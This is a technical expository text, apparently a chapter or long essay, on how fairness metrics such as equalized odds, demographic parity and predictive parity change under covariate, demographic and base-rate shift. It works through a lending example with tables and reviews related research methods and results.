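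Their 2021 experiments found fairer predictions on tasks that were not used to train the representation. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods fail to remove group information, and they suspect that positive results like these came from removing only some of it. Consistent with this, marginal alignment narrowed the equalized odds gap in their own X-ray results, but probes could still recover sex from the aligned representation with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64.

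Class-conditional alignment guarantees label-conditional independence only for the label used in training. The guarantee covers any later model that predicts that label from the representation, and it survives some changes in base rates. It does not cover an employer who takes a representation aligned among people who repay their loans and uses it to predict who will leave a job.

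## If P(Y|X,Z) stays fixed, do the fairness metrics stay fixed?

Most fairness metrics do not stay fixed. When P(Y|X,Z) is fixed, a person with given features and group membership has the same chance of a positive label in both domains. But true positive rates, false positive rates, acceptance rates and precision are averages over people, so they can still change when the mix of people changes.

### The metrics as averages over features

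Write p(x,z) for P(Y=1|x,z), which stable labelling makes equal in source and target. Write q(x|z) for P_target(x|z), the share of group z in the target that has features x. The classifier itself does not change. In the target, the share of group z that is both positive and accepted is the sum of p(x,z)·q(x|z) over every x that the classifier accepts. The share that is positive at all is the same sum over every x. Dividing the first by the second gives the true positive rate:

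True positive rate = [sum over accepted x of p(x,z)·q(x|z)] / [sum over all x of p(x,z)·q(x|z)]

For the false positive rate, negatives take the place of positives:

False positive rate = [sum over accepted x of (1 − p(x,z))·q(x|z)] / [sum over all x of (1 − p(x,z))·q(x|z)]

The other two need only the accepted people in the numerator:

Acceptance rate = sum over accepted x of q(x|z)

Precision = [sum over accepted x of p(x,z)·q(x|z)] / [sum over accepted x of q(x|z)]

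If the classifier accepts some x by lottery, each such x counts in proportion to its chance of acceptance.

All four metrics can change even when P(Y|X,Z) stays fixed, because their formulas all contain q, the distribution of features within the group. The formulas do not contain P(Z), so changing only the sizes of the groups leaves the metrics unchanged.

### One group's applicants change

The lender in the original loan example accepts only band H, and applicants in bands L, M and H have repayment chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The lender now opens a branch in another city. Group A's applicants there are spread across the bands as before, but group B's fall into L, M and H in shares of 7/15, 5/15 and 3/15. Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, call this an asymmetric covariate shift because only one group's feature distribution changes. They expect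 it where a group is scarce in the training data, as small advertisers are in data for predicting ad clicks.

| | Either group, source | Group B, new branch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in L, M, H | 100, 100, 100 | 140, 100, 60 |
| Repayers in L, M, H | 20, 50, 80 | 28, 50, 48 |
| Defaulters in L, M, H | 80, 50, 20 | 112, 50, 12 |
| Base rate | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| True positive rate | 80/150 = 0.533 | 48/126 = 0.381 |
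| False positive rate | 20/150 = 0.133 | 12/174 = 0.069 |
| Acceptance rate | 100/300 = 0.333 | 60/300 = 0.200 |
| Precision | 80/100 = 0.800 | 48/60 = 0.800 |

Demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalized odds all held exactly at the source, but all three fail at the new branch, even though neither the rule nor anyone's chance of repaying has changed. Among people who would repay, those in B now have a 38% chance of a loan, compared with 53% for those in A.

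The usual performance figures barely reflect this change. The lender made 90 mistakes per 300 applicants in B at the source (20 in L, 50 in M, 20 in H), and it makes 90 at the new branch (28, 50 and 12). Accuracy in B is therefore still 70%, and AUROC falls only from 0.77 to 0.75.

Precision stays the same here because the lender accepts only one band. Everyone it accepts has a repayment chance of 0.8, so the average is 0.8 however many people it accepts. If the lender also accepted band M, 130 of the 200 accepted applicants in each group at the source would repay, a precision of 0.65. At the new branch, 98 of B's 160 accepted applicants would repay, a precision of 0.61, and predictive parity would fail too. Precision always lies between the lowest and highest repayment chances among accepted people, here 0.5 and 0.8, so it can change less when those chances are closer together.

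Moving the cut-off doesn't restore equal error rates either. When M and H are accepted, the true positive rates are 0.867 in A and 0.778 in B. B has 1.4 times as many applicants as A in L, the same number in M and 0.6 times as many in H, so the ratio of B to A falls as the score rises. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* proves that when a calibrated model's risk distributions are ordered this way and the groups' base rates differ, the true positive, false positive and acceptance rates must also differ.

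If A's applicants had shifted in the same way as B's, the rates would have fallen but every gap would have stayed at zero. That depends on the two groups having the same starting distribution and the same repayment chances in each band. Most lenders who satisfy equalized odds will have done so by correcting for a difference between the groups, and in that case even a change for the better can make them violate it.

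The lottery from the covariate-difference example shows how a fairness correction can cause a violation in a new domain. B had fewer applicants in band H than A, and the lender equalized the error rates at 0.40 and 0.10 partly by accepting all of B's band H and 16% of its band M. At a new branch where B's applicants have caught up with A's, at 100 per band, the same lottery accepts 88 of B's 150 repayers and 28 of its 150 defaulters. B's rates rise to 0.587 and 0.187, while A's stay at 0.40 and 0.10. Accepting band H in both groups, without the correction, would have satisfied equalized odds at this branch.

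Experiments on benchmark data show corrected models drifting in the same way. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020), Rezaei, Liu and colleagues drew source and target samples from German credit records, making the samples differ by increasing amounts. They tested the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues and a logistic regression with a fairness constraint, both of which equalize true positive rates between men and women on the source. For both methods, the gap on the target tended to grow with the shift. Havaldar and colleagues (2023) found the same on the Adult dataset with adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model cannot recover the group. The model's equalized odds gap and error rate both rose as they strengthened the shift. Both studies created the shift artificially, so the results show the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of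 its usual size.

### What stable labelling does preserve

The Bayes-optimal score given X and Z is p(x,z), so under stable labelling the best score in the source domain is also the best in the target. An optimal score is calibrated within each group, so calibration and sufficiency also carry over, but predictive parity may not, as the M-and-H variant shows.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves a version of this for medical risk models. The miscalibration at x is the distance between the score and the true chance of the outcome at x. If it is zero for every kind of patient in the training population, its average is zero in any population made up of those kinds of patient. The theorem does not cover students with no credit history at the new branch if the source had no such students, because the source data then contain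 no information about their chance of repayment.

The theorem also requires more than ordinary calibration. Suppose the lender's score is 0.2 for band L and 0.65 for both M and H. This score is calibrated at the source, since 130 of the 200 people with the higher score repay. At the new branch, the share who repay at that score is still 65% in A but 61% in B, so both calibration and sufficiency fail. The score matched only the average repayment rate across M and H, not the rate in either band, and that average changed in B.

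A score that is not exactly optimal can still be multicalibrated, meaning calibrated overall and within each of a large family of subgroups. In the example, requiring calibration separately for M and H would force different scores, 0.5 and 0.8. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration carries over to a target domain under covariate shift. Roughly, the family of subgroups has to be rich enough to approximate the ratio between the target's and the source's feature distributions. If it is not, the score can lose calibration on the target.

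Stable labelling also preserves the error rate at each x. In any city, the lender wrongly rejects 20% of band L and 50% of band M, and wrongly accepts 20% of band H. An evaluator can therefore check whether B's error rate within each band is the same at the new branch. If it is, the change in B's true positive rate comes from the mix of applicants. If the error rate within a band has changed by more than chance would explain, labelling has probably changed.

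Some gaps in the records are harmless for the same reason. Pfohl and colleagues show that if the chance of entering the training data depends only on X or only on group, the optimal predictor given both still satisfies sufficiency in the full population. This result applies to a lender that has repayment records only for certain bands, though not to the bands with no records. If defaulters drop out of the records, selection depends on Y and changes P(Y|X,Z), so the result no longer applies.

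These are properties of scores and of individual feature values, and they don't imply equalized odds. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh et al., 2021) simulated a flu-diagnosis model for use at several sites. The model could use a patient's exposure to the virus, age group and temperature, and the sites differed in their patients' ages and in how well they measured temperature. A model that used all three features lost accuracy as the sites diverged, while one that left out temperature kept its accuracy, because the chance of flu given exposure and age group was the same everywhere. But the model without temperature violated equalized odds between adults and children more than the other model did.

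Van Amsterdam's argument also predicts that AUROC will vary more between hospitals for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, because stable labelling is more plausible for prognosis (age and cholesterol now, a heart attack later) than for diagnosis from symptoms. Van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models, measuring how much of each model's original advantage over guessing was gained or lost. The variance of that change was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data had no measure of calibration, so the argument's prediction about calibration remains untested.

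*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that differences in error rates between groups reveal more about the shapes of the groups' risk distributions than about the quality of the decisions. The same applies to differences between sites in a fairness audit. Creditworthy applicants in B are turned away more often at the new branch, but this lower true positive rate does not show that the lender has started to treat B worse.

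### How badly can fairness fail?

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, asked how far the metrics can move if the feature distribution can change without limit. The demographic parity gap can reach its maximum. For any rule that does not give everyone the same decision, and any division of people into two non-empty groups, there is a population in which the rule accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

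To prove this, we only need one kind of person in A and one kind in B who get opposite decisions. If the rule gives everyone in A the same decision, someone in B must get the other one, because the rule is not constant. If it accepts some of A and rejects others, anyone from B can be paired with a member of A who gets the opposite decision. A population split evenly between these two kinds of people has a demographic parity gap of 1. In the loan example, this is a city where every applicant from A is in band H and every applicant from B is in band L.

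The parallel claim for equalized odds assumes that features determine the label, so p(x,z) is always 0 or 1. It also assumes that neither the true labelling nor the rule is constant, and that the rule is neither identical to the labelling nor its exact opposite. The last two cases are excluded because a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds in every population, as does its opposite, which is wrong about everyone in both groups. Under these conditions, the rule has an unfairness of at least 0.5 in some population, where unfairness is half the gap in false negative rates between the groups plus half the gap in false positive rates.

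The proof sorts people into four cells by true label and decision. The conditions guarantee that at least three are occupied, so two occupied cells share a true label. Suppose that label is positive, so one cell holds accepted positives and the other holds rejected positives. If one group has accepted positives and the other has rejected positives, the proof assigns half the population to each of these two subgroups. One group then has a false negative rate of 0 and the other a rate of 1, which gives the 0.5.

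The remaining possibility is that one group has no real positives. Its false negative rate is then undefined, and Lechner and colleagues set it to zero. They complete the proof by filling the other group with rejected positives. The "unfairness" in this case comes from that convention, because the first group has no positives to compare with.

When outcomes are uncertain, as they are for loans, both error-rate gaps can reach 1. This happens in the city where all of A is in band H and all of B is in band L, because the lender accepts every repayer and every defaulter in A and rejects all of them in B. The same construction works for any non-constant rule, provided that the kind of people the rule accepts and the kind it rejects each include both positives and negatives.

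### Two tasks, one population

The next result holds the features fixed and varies the label. An organisation wants to publish a representation of its data that other people can use for two different tasks, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will stay in a job for a year. Both tasks concern the same population, features determine both labels, and the groups' base rates differ for at least one label. Lechner and colleagues state as their main theorem that no representation can meet both of these demands:

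- Every rule that anyone could build on the representation satisfies equalized odds, for both tasks.
- The representation allows perfect prediction of both labels.

The proof shows that the second demand conflicts with the first. If perfect prediction is possible, someone can build a perfect predictor of who will stay in their job and use it to decide who gets a loan. Suppose 40 of A's 50 repayers stay in their jobs but only 20 of B's 40 do. This loan rule then has a true positive rate of 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, so the first demand fails.

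To avoid this, the perfect predictor of each label has to satisfy equalized odds for the other. The two labels split each group into four cells. If the job predictor is fair for the loan task, the ratio of stayers to leavers among repayers is the same in A as in B, and so is the ratio among defaulters. If the loan predictor is fair for the job task, the ratio of repayers to defaulters is also the same in both groups, both among stayers and among leavers. When no cell is empty, these ratios determine each cell's share of its group, so each cell makes up the same share of A as of B. Both base rates are then equal across groups, which contradicts the assumption.

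The theorem as stated fails when the two labels are exact opposites, such as "will repay" and "will default". Two of the four cells are then empty, and no condition links the other two. A one-bit representation containing only the repayment label therefore meets both demands whatever the base rates are. Rules based on it can only accept everyone, nobody, the repayers or the defaulters, and all four satisfy equalized odds for both tasks. Although this case is hardly useful, the theorem must exclude it, along with identical labels.

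Even with a single task, predictive parity can't be guaranteed for every rule. Any representation allows a rule that accepts everyone, and that rule's precision in each group is the group's base rate. At the lender's first branch, this precision was 0.5 in both groups. At the new branch, it would be 0.5 in A and 0.42 in B.

### From the worst case to ordinary shifts

Lechner and colleagues call the search for a representation that guarantees fairness across tasks "basically a futile effort". They are right about an unconditional guarantee, but their proofs rely on strong requirements. The guarantee must hold under a shift of any size and against a user who is trying to discriminate. The two-task theorem also requires perfect prediction. Shen and colleagues do not contradict these proofs, because their positive results concern approximate fairness on a known population.

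In the 2022 conference version, *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, Lechner and Ben-David defend the practical relevance of their results by pointing out that applicants differ between branches, loan sizes and years. This is true, but one of their examples doesn't support the argument. It contrasts a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other with a bank branch that has 80 and 37 applicants. A group's acceptance rate doesn't depend on group sizes, so a rule that accepts a third of each group in the training data will still accept about a third of each at the branch, as long as the features within each group are distributed as before.

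What matters, then, is how far features move within groups. Chen and colleagues give a bound that depends on this. For each x, let the weight ω(x) be the share of the group with features x in the target, divided by the share at the source. The change in the group's acceptance rate equals the covariance, at the source, between ω and acceptance, and a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. With β for the group's acceptance rate at the source,

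demographic parity gap in target ≤ gap at source + sum over the two groups of √(β(1 − β) × Var(ω))

For group B at the new branch, the weights are 1.4, 1 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.107. Since β is 1/3, the bound implies that the gap can grow by at most 0.154, and it grows by 0.133. In the worst-case city, where each group falls entirely in a single band, the variance is 2 in both groups, nearly nineteen times as large. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to what will happen at this branch, but even a fairly modest shift cut B's true positive rate by more than a quarter.

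Some ordinary shifts happen because people respond to the decision rule. In a model that Chen and colleagues analyse, applicants just below the threshold try to improve their features, and their chance of being qualified rises accordingly, so labelling stays stable. Features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applicants nearest the threshold are most likely to succeed. If members of A can improve by up to 0.2 and members of B by up to 0.1, acceptance rates rise by 0.10 in A and 0.05 in B, and a lender who began with demographic parity ends up with a gap of 0.05.

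In 2022, Chen and colleagues also compared their bounds with real shifts, using about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. The task was to predict incomes above $50,000, and the groups were men and women. Between states, the features shifted far more than the label, so stable labelling was a reasonable approximation. Within states over time, the label shifted more than the features, possibly because $50,000 is a fixed sum and wages were rising. For moves between states, the demographic parity bound was informative only for some choices of threshold. The corresponding bound for equalized odds was always above the actual gap and came closest to it for accurate classifiers.

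Restricting the kind of shift as well as its size can give stronger guarantees. Taturyan and colleagues consider shifts that change only the mix of groups among people with a given label. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds, its overall true and false positive rates stay the same under such a shift, because each is an average of group rates that are equal. This setting holds P(X|Y,Z) fixed, and Asiaee and Aryan prove that under this assumption each group's error rates stay the same, unlike in the loan example.

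A lender who trusts stable labelling can still estimate the fairness metrics at a new branch without any loan outcomes from it. The lender can estimate p(x,z) from old loans and q(x|z) from the new branch's application forms. Methods that correct for covariate shift without target labels start from these estimates. In the example, the lender could have calculated B's true positive rate of 0.381 before the branch made any loans.

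## Which fairness metrics survive a change in group sizes or base rates?

A demographic shift changes only the sizes of the groups, so a fixed classifier keeps the same metrics within each group and the same gaps between groups.

Population averages do change with group sizes. In an example from Taturyan and colleagues, a model makes a positive prediction for 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. If group 1 makes up a share s of the population, the overall positive rate is 0.8 − 0.4s. This rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as s rises from 0 to 1, while the gap between the groups stays at 0.4.

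Some measures of unfairness compare a group's rate with the population average, so a reported rise in unfairness can come from a change in group sizes alone. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the largest distance between any group's rate and the overall rate. If two groups have rates of 80% and 40%, that distance is 0.2 when the groups are equal in size, but 0.36 when one group makes up 90% of the population.

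Group sizes also matter when someone retrains the model. In the income bracket whose repayment rate fell from 0.6 to 0.5 when the share of B applicants rose, a model without access to Z would learn the rate in its training data. A lender who requires a rate of 0.55 would therefore accept the bracket after training on the first mix and reject it after training on the second, even though nobody's chance of repaying has changed.

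A change in the proportions of one set of groups can also upset fairness between other groups. Suppose a lender's true positive rate is 0.8 for young women and old men, and 0.4 for old women and young men. If half the repayers of each sex are young, the rate is 0.6 for both sexes. If three quarters are young, it is 0.7 for women and 0.5 for men.

### A guarantee for changing group sizes

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shifty, an algorithm that returns a model only if the model passes a fairness test for the target population. As Barrainkua and colleagues describe it, the user supplies either the group proportions in the target population or an interval for each proportion. Shifty splits the training data in two, trains a fair model on the first part by any method, and uses the second part to compute a high-confidence upper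 bound on the model's unfairness in the target population. The model passes if this bound is low enough.

In 2026 Taturyan and colleagues compared Shifty with their own method in the setting where the target proportions are unknown. Shifty's models were very fair but not very accurate. On COMPAS their accuracy stayed close to 0.5, and on Adult it was up to 0.3 below that of an unconstrained model. At some fairness tolerances, up to five of ten runs returned no model. The researchers did not test the easier setting, in which the user knows the proportions.

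### Base rates change but presentation does not

To see what a group prevalence shift does to the error rates, let d(x,z) be the chance that the classifier accepts a person with features x in group z, which is 0 or 1 unless it uses a lottery. Then

P(Ŷ=1|Y=y,Z=z) = sum over all x of d(x,z) · P(x|Y=y,z)

The first factor stays fixed because the classifier does, and the second because presentation is stable. The left side is the true positive rate when y=1 and the false positive rate when y=0, so neither rate can change. If equalized odds held at the source, it holds in the target, and any gap at the source stays the same size. This is the central theorem of Asiaee and Aryan, who note that it still holds if group sizes change at the same time.

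The proof works for any function of the features and group, so it also covers each group's AUROC and the average scores of its positives and negatives. For the same reason, a representation aligned within each label stays aligned, as Parikh and colleagues point out.

In the loan example, suppose group B's base rate falls from 1/2 to 1/6, while the distribution over the bands stays the same among its repayers and among its defaulters. To keep the counts whole, let B now have 900 applicants, with 150 repayers, as before, and 750 defaulters, five times as many as before.

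| | Either group, source | Group B, target |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in L, M, H | 100, 100, 100 | 420, 300, 180 |
| Repayers in L, M, H | 20, 50, 80 | 20, 50, 80 |
| Defaulters in L, M, H | 80, 50, 20 | 400, 250, 100 |
| Base rate | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| True positive rate | 80/150 = 0.533 | 80/150 = 0.533 |
| False positive rate | 20/150 = 0.133 | 100/750 = 0.133 |
| Acceptance rate | 100/300 = 0.333 | 180/900 = 0.200 |
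| Precision | 80/100 = 0.800 | 80/180 = 0.444 |

Equalized odds survives, while demographic parity and predictive parity fail. B's applicants fall into L, M and H in shares of 7/15, 5/15 and 3/15, the same shares as at the new branch under stable labelling, where the true positive rate fell to 0.381 and precision stayed at 0.8. The lender could not tell from application forms alone which of these two situations it was in.

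### When demographic parity survives

If π is a group's base rate, true positives make up a share π · TPR of the group and false positives a share (1 − π) · FPR. The acceptance rate is their sum:

acceptance rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR = FPR + π · (TPR − FPR)

Under stable presentation, only the base rate π can change, so the acceptance rate changes linearly with π, with slope TPR − FPR. In the loan example the slope is 0.4, so when B's base rate fell by 0.333, its acceptance rate fell by 0.133.

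If demographic parity held before the shift, it holds afterwards only if both acceptance rates changed by the same amount. With a prime for values in the target, the condition is

(π′_A − π_A) · (TPR_A − FPR_A) = (π′_B − π_B) · (TPR_B − FPR_B)

Asiaee and Aryan write this condition as a ratio and call the result "shift-robust impossibility". A classifier that is no better than chance in either group always meets the condition. If only one group's base rate changes, parity holds only if the classifier is no better than chance in that group. If both change, a better-than-chance classifier can keep parity only when the two changes happen to balance.

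In a remark, Asiaee and Aryan also say that demographic parity is robust when every group's base rate changes by the same ratio. That isn't true in general. Here both base rates halve:

| Group | Base rate before | TPR | FPR | Acceptance before | Acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Both slopes are 0.4, but A's base rate fell by 0.25 and B's by only 0.125. If the groups start at parity, a proportional change in their base rates preserves parity only if they also have the same false positive rate.

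### When predictive parity survives

In the same notation,

precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR]

It is easier to see what a shift does if we write this as odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

Stable presentation fixes the last bracket, so whatever factor multiplies a group's prior odds, π/(1 − π), also multiplies the odds form of its precision. B's prior odds fell from 1 to 1/5. The odds for its precision fell from 4 to 4/5, which is a precision of 0.444. If two groups start with equal precision, they keep it only if both groups' prior odds change by the same factor. (The exception is a classifier that never accepts a negative, whose precision is always 1.)

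Asiaee and Aryan state the condition in a more complicated form, as a nonlinear constraint that depends on the classifier's error rates. As an alternative, they list the case where both groups have the same ratio of TPR to FPR. Equal ratios are not enough for predictive parity, which fails in the loan example even though the ratio is 4 in both groups.

A shift that preserves predictive parity will usually break demographic parity. Suppose two groups have base rates of repayment of 0.8 and 0.5, and a recession halves the odds of repayment in both. The base rates fall to 0.67 and 0.33, a drop of 13 points in one group and 17 in the other. Because the drops differ, a classifier with the same slope in both groups would lose demographic parity.

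Precision can also change much faster than the acceptance rate when positives are rare. For example, a medical test might flag 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. If the disease rate falls from 2% to 1%, the share of people flagged falls from 11.6% to 10.8%, but precision falls from 16% to 8%.

The same reasoning applies at each value of a score. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of repayment in A, but only a 44% chance in B. Sufficiency survives only if both groups' prior odds change by the same factor, and calibration within a group fails whenever its base rate changes. A single factor per group is enough to correct the scores, and Asiaee and Aryan's correction algorithm, TAP-GPPS, uses this fact.

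But repairing the scores can break equalized odds. If the lender accepts only applicants with at least a 50% chance of repaying, the corrected scores exclude everyone in B, whose true positive rate drops to zero. Asiaee and Aryan recommend equalized odds as an attractive criterion where base rates are likely to shift, because it needs no adaptation. That is right if the lender leaves its rule unchanged, but 100 of the 180 loans to B now end in default, which gives the lender a strong reason to change it.

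### The drift experiment

Asiaee and Aryan checked their formulas on synthetic data with two features and two groups. Within each group and label, the features followed a fixed normal distribution. The researchers set the two groups' base rates to 0.3 and 0.5 in the source, and varied them in the target from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1.

The equalized odds gap, here the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, stayed at about 0.03 throughout. The demographic parity gap was close to zero when the groups' base rates matched and rose linearly to more than 0.2 at the largest shifts, while the precision gap followed a curve. The formulas closely predicted the demographic parity and precision gaps using only error rates measured at the source.

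Since the researchers generated the data with stable presentation, the experiment confirms the algebra and shows that sampling noise is small, but it provides no evidence that real populations shift in this way. The same is true of their test on Adult, where they resampled people within each combination of sex and income to set the base rates. An uncorrected model had a demographic parity gap of 0.149 when the two sexes' base rates were 0.20 and 0.25, and 0.216 when they were 0.08 and 0.45. The base rates alone can't explain the 0.149 gap, because if the error rates had been equal across the sexes, a base-rate difference of 0.05 could have produced a gap of at most 0.05.

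### When the link between label and group changes

Roh and colleagues call dependence shift "correlation shift" and measure the link between label and group by the ordinary correlation coefficient between Y and Z, with both coded as 0 or 1:

correlation = [P(Y=1|Z=1) − P(Y=1|Z=0)] × √[P(Z=1)P(Z=0) / (P(Y=1)P(Y=0))]

The correlation between label and group is proportional to the difference in base rates if the overall share of positives and each group's share of the population stay fixed. If those shares change, the correlation can be misleading. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 in two groups of equal size, the correlation is 0.2. If the group with the higher rate shrinks to a tenth of the population, the correlation falls to 0.12, although neither base rate has changed. The difference in base rates is a better guide, and the method of Roh and colleagues uses it.

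That difference limits what fair training can achieve. Under demographic parity, two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates, so parity costs more accuracy where label and group are closely linked. Roh and colleagues also consider classifiers that aim for demographic parity and equalized odds together. If neither gap exceeds ε, then

|difference in base rates| × |TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε

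After B's base rate falls in the loan example, the left side is 0.333 × 0.4 = 0.133. Any classifier that separates repayers from defaulters this well must therefore have a gap of at least 0.067 on one of the two criteria.

Equalized odds alone has no such limit, but Roh and colleagues found in simulations that imperfect classifiers had a worse trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds when the correlation was higher.

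A model trained for demographic parity on data where label and group are strongly linked may be less accurate than it could be where the link is weak, and it may also be unfair there. To prevent this, Roh and colleagues first estimate the difference in base rates between groups from a small target sample that records only label and group. They then resample the training data, changing the proportions of the four combinations of label and group until the difference in base rates matches the estimate. Finally, they apply an existing fair training method to the resampled data.

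Their 2023 experiments tested this with logistic regression. In one synthetic test, the difference in base rates between groups was half as large in the target data as in the training data. FairBatch, a method that adjusts how often each group appears in training batches, had a demographic parity unfairness of 0.048. Resampling before training reduced this to 0.003, the same as training FairBatch on the target distribution. When the target difference was a tenth of the training difference, resampling reduced unfairness from 0.108 to 0.003.

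The gains were smaller on COMPAS, where FairBatch's unfairness fell from 0.038 to 0.027. For demographic parity and equalized odds together, adversarial debiasing did slightly worse with resampling than without it (0.117 against 0.111), but the difference was well within the variation between runs. Matching the target's link between label and group worked better than a standard alternative, which reweights the training data to remove that link as far as possible. The alternative often increased unfairness. On COMPAS, it raised FairBatch's unfairness for demographic parity from 0.038 to 0.094.

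These tests resampled people within each combination of label and group, so presentation was stable by construction. In a harder test, Roh and colleagues trained models on Adult, from the 1990s, and used them on census data from the 2010s, where the features had shifted too. From 1,000 people, they estimated the difference between men's and women's base rates as 0.140, when the true difference was 0.147. Resampling still improved on fair training alone.

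### Fairness as stability under resampling

Taturyan and colleagues (September 2026) define a predictor as fair if its overall prediction rate stays stable when the mix of groups changes. In their example, the groups have positive prediction rates of 0.8 and 0.4, so the overall positive rate can move by up to 0.4, which is the demographic parity gap. The overall rate is the same for every mix if and only if demographic parity holds.

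Equality of opportunity corresponds to changing the mix of groups only among people with Y=1. Presentation stays fixed, but the groups' base rates may change, because fixed base rates could make the new mix impossible. The overall true positive rate then changes linearly with the mix, and it can change by at most the gap between the groups' true positive rates. Equalized odds corresponds to changing the mix among people with Y=0 as well.

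This kind of stability does not protect demographic parity against a change in base rates. In the source domain, the lender accepts a third of each group, so its overall acceptance rate stays at a third for any mix of A and B. But any fall in B's base rate breaks the lender's demographic parity.

In practice, the approach also lets users control the overall prediction rate. An ordinary fairness constraint limits the gap between groups but can leave the overall rate far from what the user intended. STABLE, the method of Taturyan and colleagues, trains 30 logistic regressions on versions of the data with different group proportions, and usually some more models on data with flipped labels. It then finds the weighted average of these models that has the lowest estimated loss while keeping the overall rate near a chosen target across a range of group proportions.

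With simulated changes in group proportions on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, STABLE stayed closest to the target rate in every setting. Its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was competitive but not always the best. For demographic parity on Adult, it lost more accuracy than the other methods at low levels of unfairness.

The more realistic test used census data on income. The researchers trained on 80,000 people in California and tested on 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents were white. The table gives the results for demographic parity. The last column shows how steeply the overall positive rate changed with the white share of a state's population.

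| Method | Accuracy | Average parity gap | Distance from target rate, worst state | Slope across states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.751 | 0.122 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| STABLE | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Constraint during training | 0.760 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.146 |
| Post-processing | 0.753 | 0.040 | 0.069 | 0.217 |
| Shifty | 0.651 | 0.006 | 0.403 | 0.042 |

The two usual approaches, constraining the model during training and post-processing its predictions, both narrowed the parity gap but left the overall rate further from the target than it was with no constraint. Shifty almost eliminated the gap, but its overall rate was far from the target, which it is not designed to match.

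The last column shows that the states differ in more than their racial mix. If only group proportions varied, the slope would equal the parity gap, but the slope is five times the gap for post-processing and a third of it for the unconstrained model. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that the states do not exactly follow their model of the shift, so STABLE's guarantee doesn't cover them. Its good results are still encouraging evidence about these 11 states.

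### Where stable presentation is plausible

Equalized odds survives a change in group sizes or base rates when P(X|Y,Z) stays fixed. Asiaee and Aryan consider this most plausible when the shift comes from baseline risk or exposure, as in their example of a disease that becomes more common but keeps the same symptoms. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a new contraceptive pill that changes how common a condition is among women but not among men.

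Parikh and colleagues also mention updated diagnostic criteria that fit one group better. This example is doubtful because wider criteria usually add patients whose symptoms differ from those of earlier patients, which changes P(X|Y=1,Z).

The distribution of symptoms among sick patients can change with the mix of mild and severe cases, even if the symptoms at each severity stay the same. Suppose a model flags 90% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones. If half of a group's sick patients are severe cases, its true positive rate is 0.65. If a screening programme then finds many more mild cases in that group, so that only a fifth are severe, the rate drops to 0.50. Equalized odds fails if the other group has had no such programme and its rate is still 0.65.

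Stable presentation is harder to defend when features cause the outcome. Asiaee and Aryan name credit risk and reoffending among their applications, but a borrower's income and debts affect repayment. If a recession causes people with good records to default, the typical defaulter has a better record than before. Age raises the same problem in the heart-failure data. The Black patients at Stanford were younger than those in Boston, so those who died at Stanford were probably younger too. The model also used blood results, which partly reflect the disease, so its features included both causes and consequences, and neither stable labelling nor stable presentation is guaranteed to hold.

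A fixed cut-off in the label's definition can also break the assumption. Chen and colleagues show that an income classifier trained on a US state's 2014 data could become less accurate and less fair by demographic parity when reused in 2018. If wages rise while the label remains "earns more than $50,000", most of the people who newly cross the cut-off were just below it before. They are likely to have less schooling or more junior jobs than those already above it, so the features of the positive class change.

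An evaluator can test the assumption of stable presentation with some labelled cases from the target. The assumption implies that, within a group, the odds of a positive label change by the same factor at every feature value. In the loan example, B's repayment odds fell by a factor of five in every band, from 0.25 to 0.05 in L, from 1 to 0.2 in M, and from 4 to 0.8 in H. If the odds had fallen by a factor of five in H but barely moved in L, the lender could no longer assume that B's true and false positive rates were unchanged.

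## Which shifts leave both accuracy and fairness intact?

Under stable labelling, the best score at the source is still the best in the target, but equalized odds can fail. Stable presentation preserves equalized odds, but scores lose their calibration wherever base rates change. A lender who wants to keep both accuracy and fairness needs both assumptions, which by Bayes' rule can rarely both hold for every feature. Singh and colleagues therefore asked whether a model could satisfy both by using only some of its features. Their answer relies on a causal graph that includes the domain as a variable.

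### A graph with the domain in it

The technique comes from *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016). It pools datasets instead of comparing them, and adds a column that records where each row came from. In a drug trial, the column would show who got the drug and who got the placebo. Asking whether the two groups fared differently is then the same as asking whether the outcome depends on the column.

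The column, denoted D, is 0 for the source and 1 for the target. Stable labelling means that Y is independent of D given X and Z, and stable presentation means that X is independent of D given Y and Z.

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) use an arrow from D to a variable to show that the variable's distribution given its direct causes may differ between domains. If there is no such arrow, that conditional distribution is the same in both domains.

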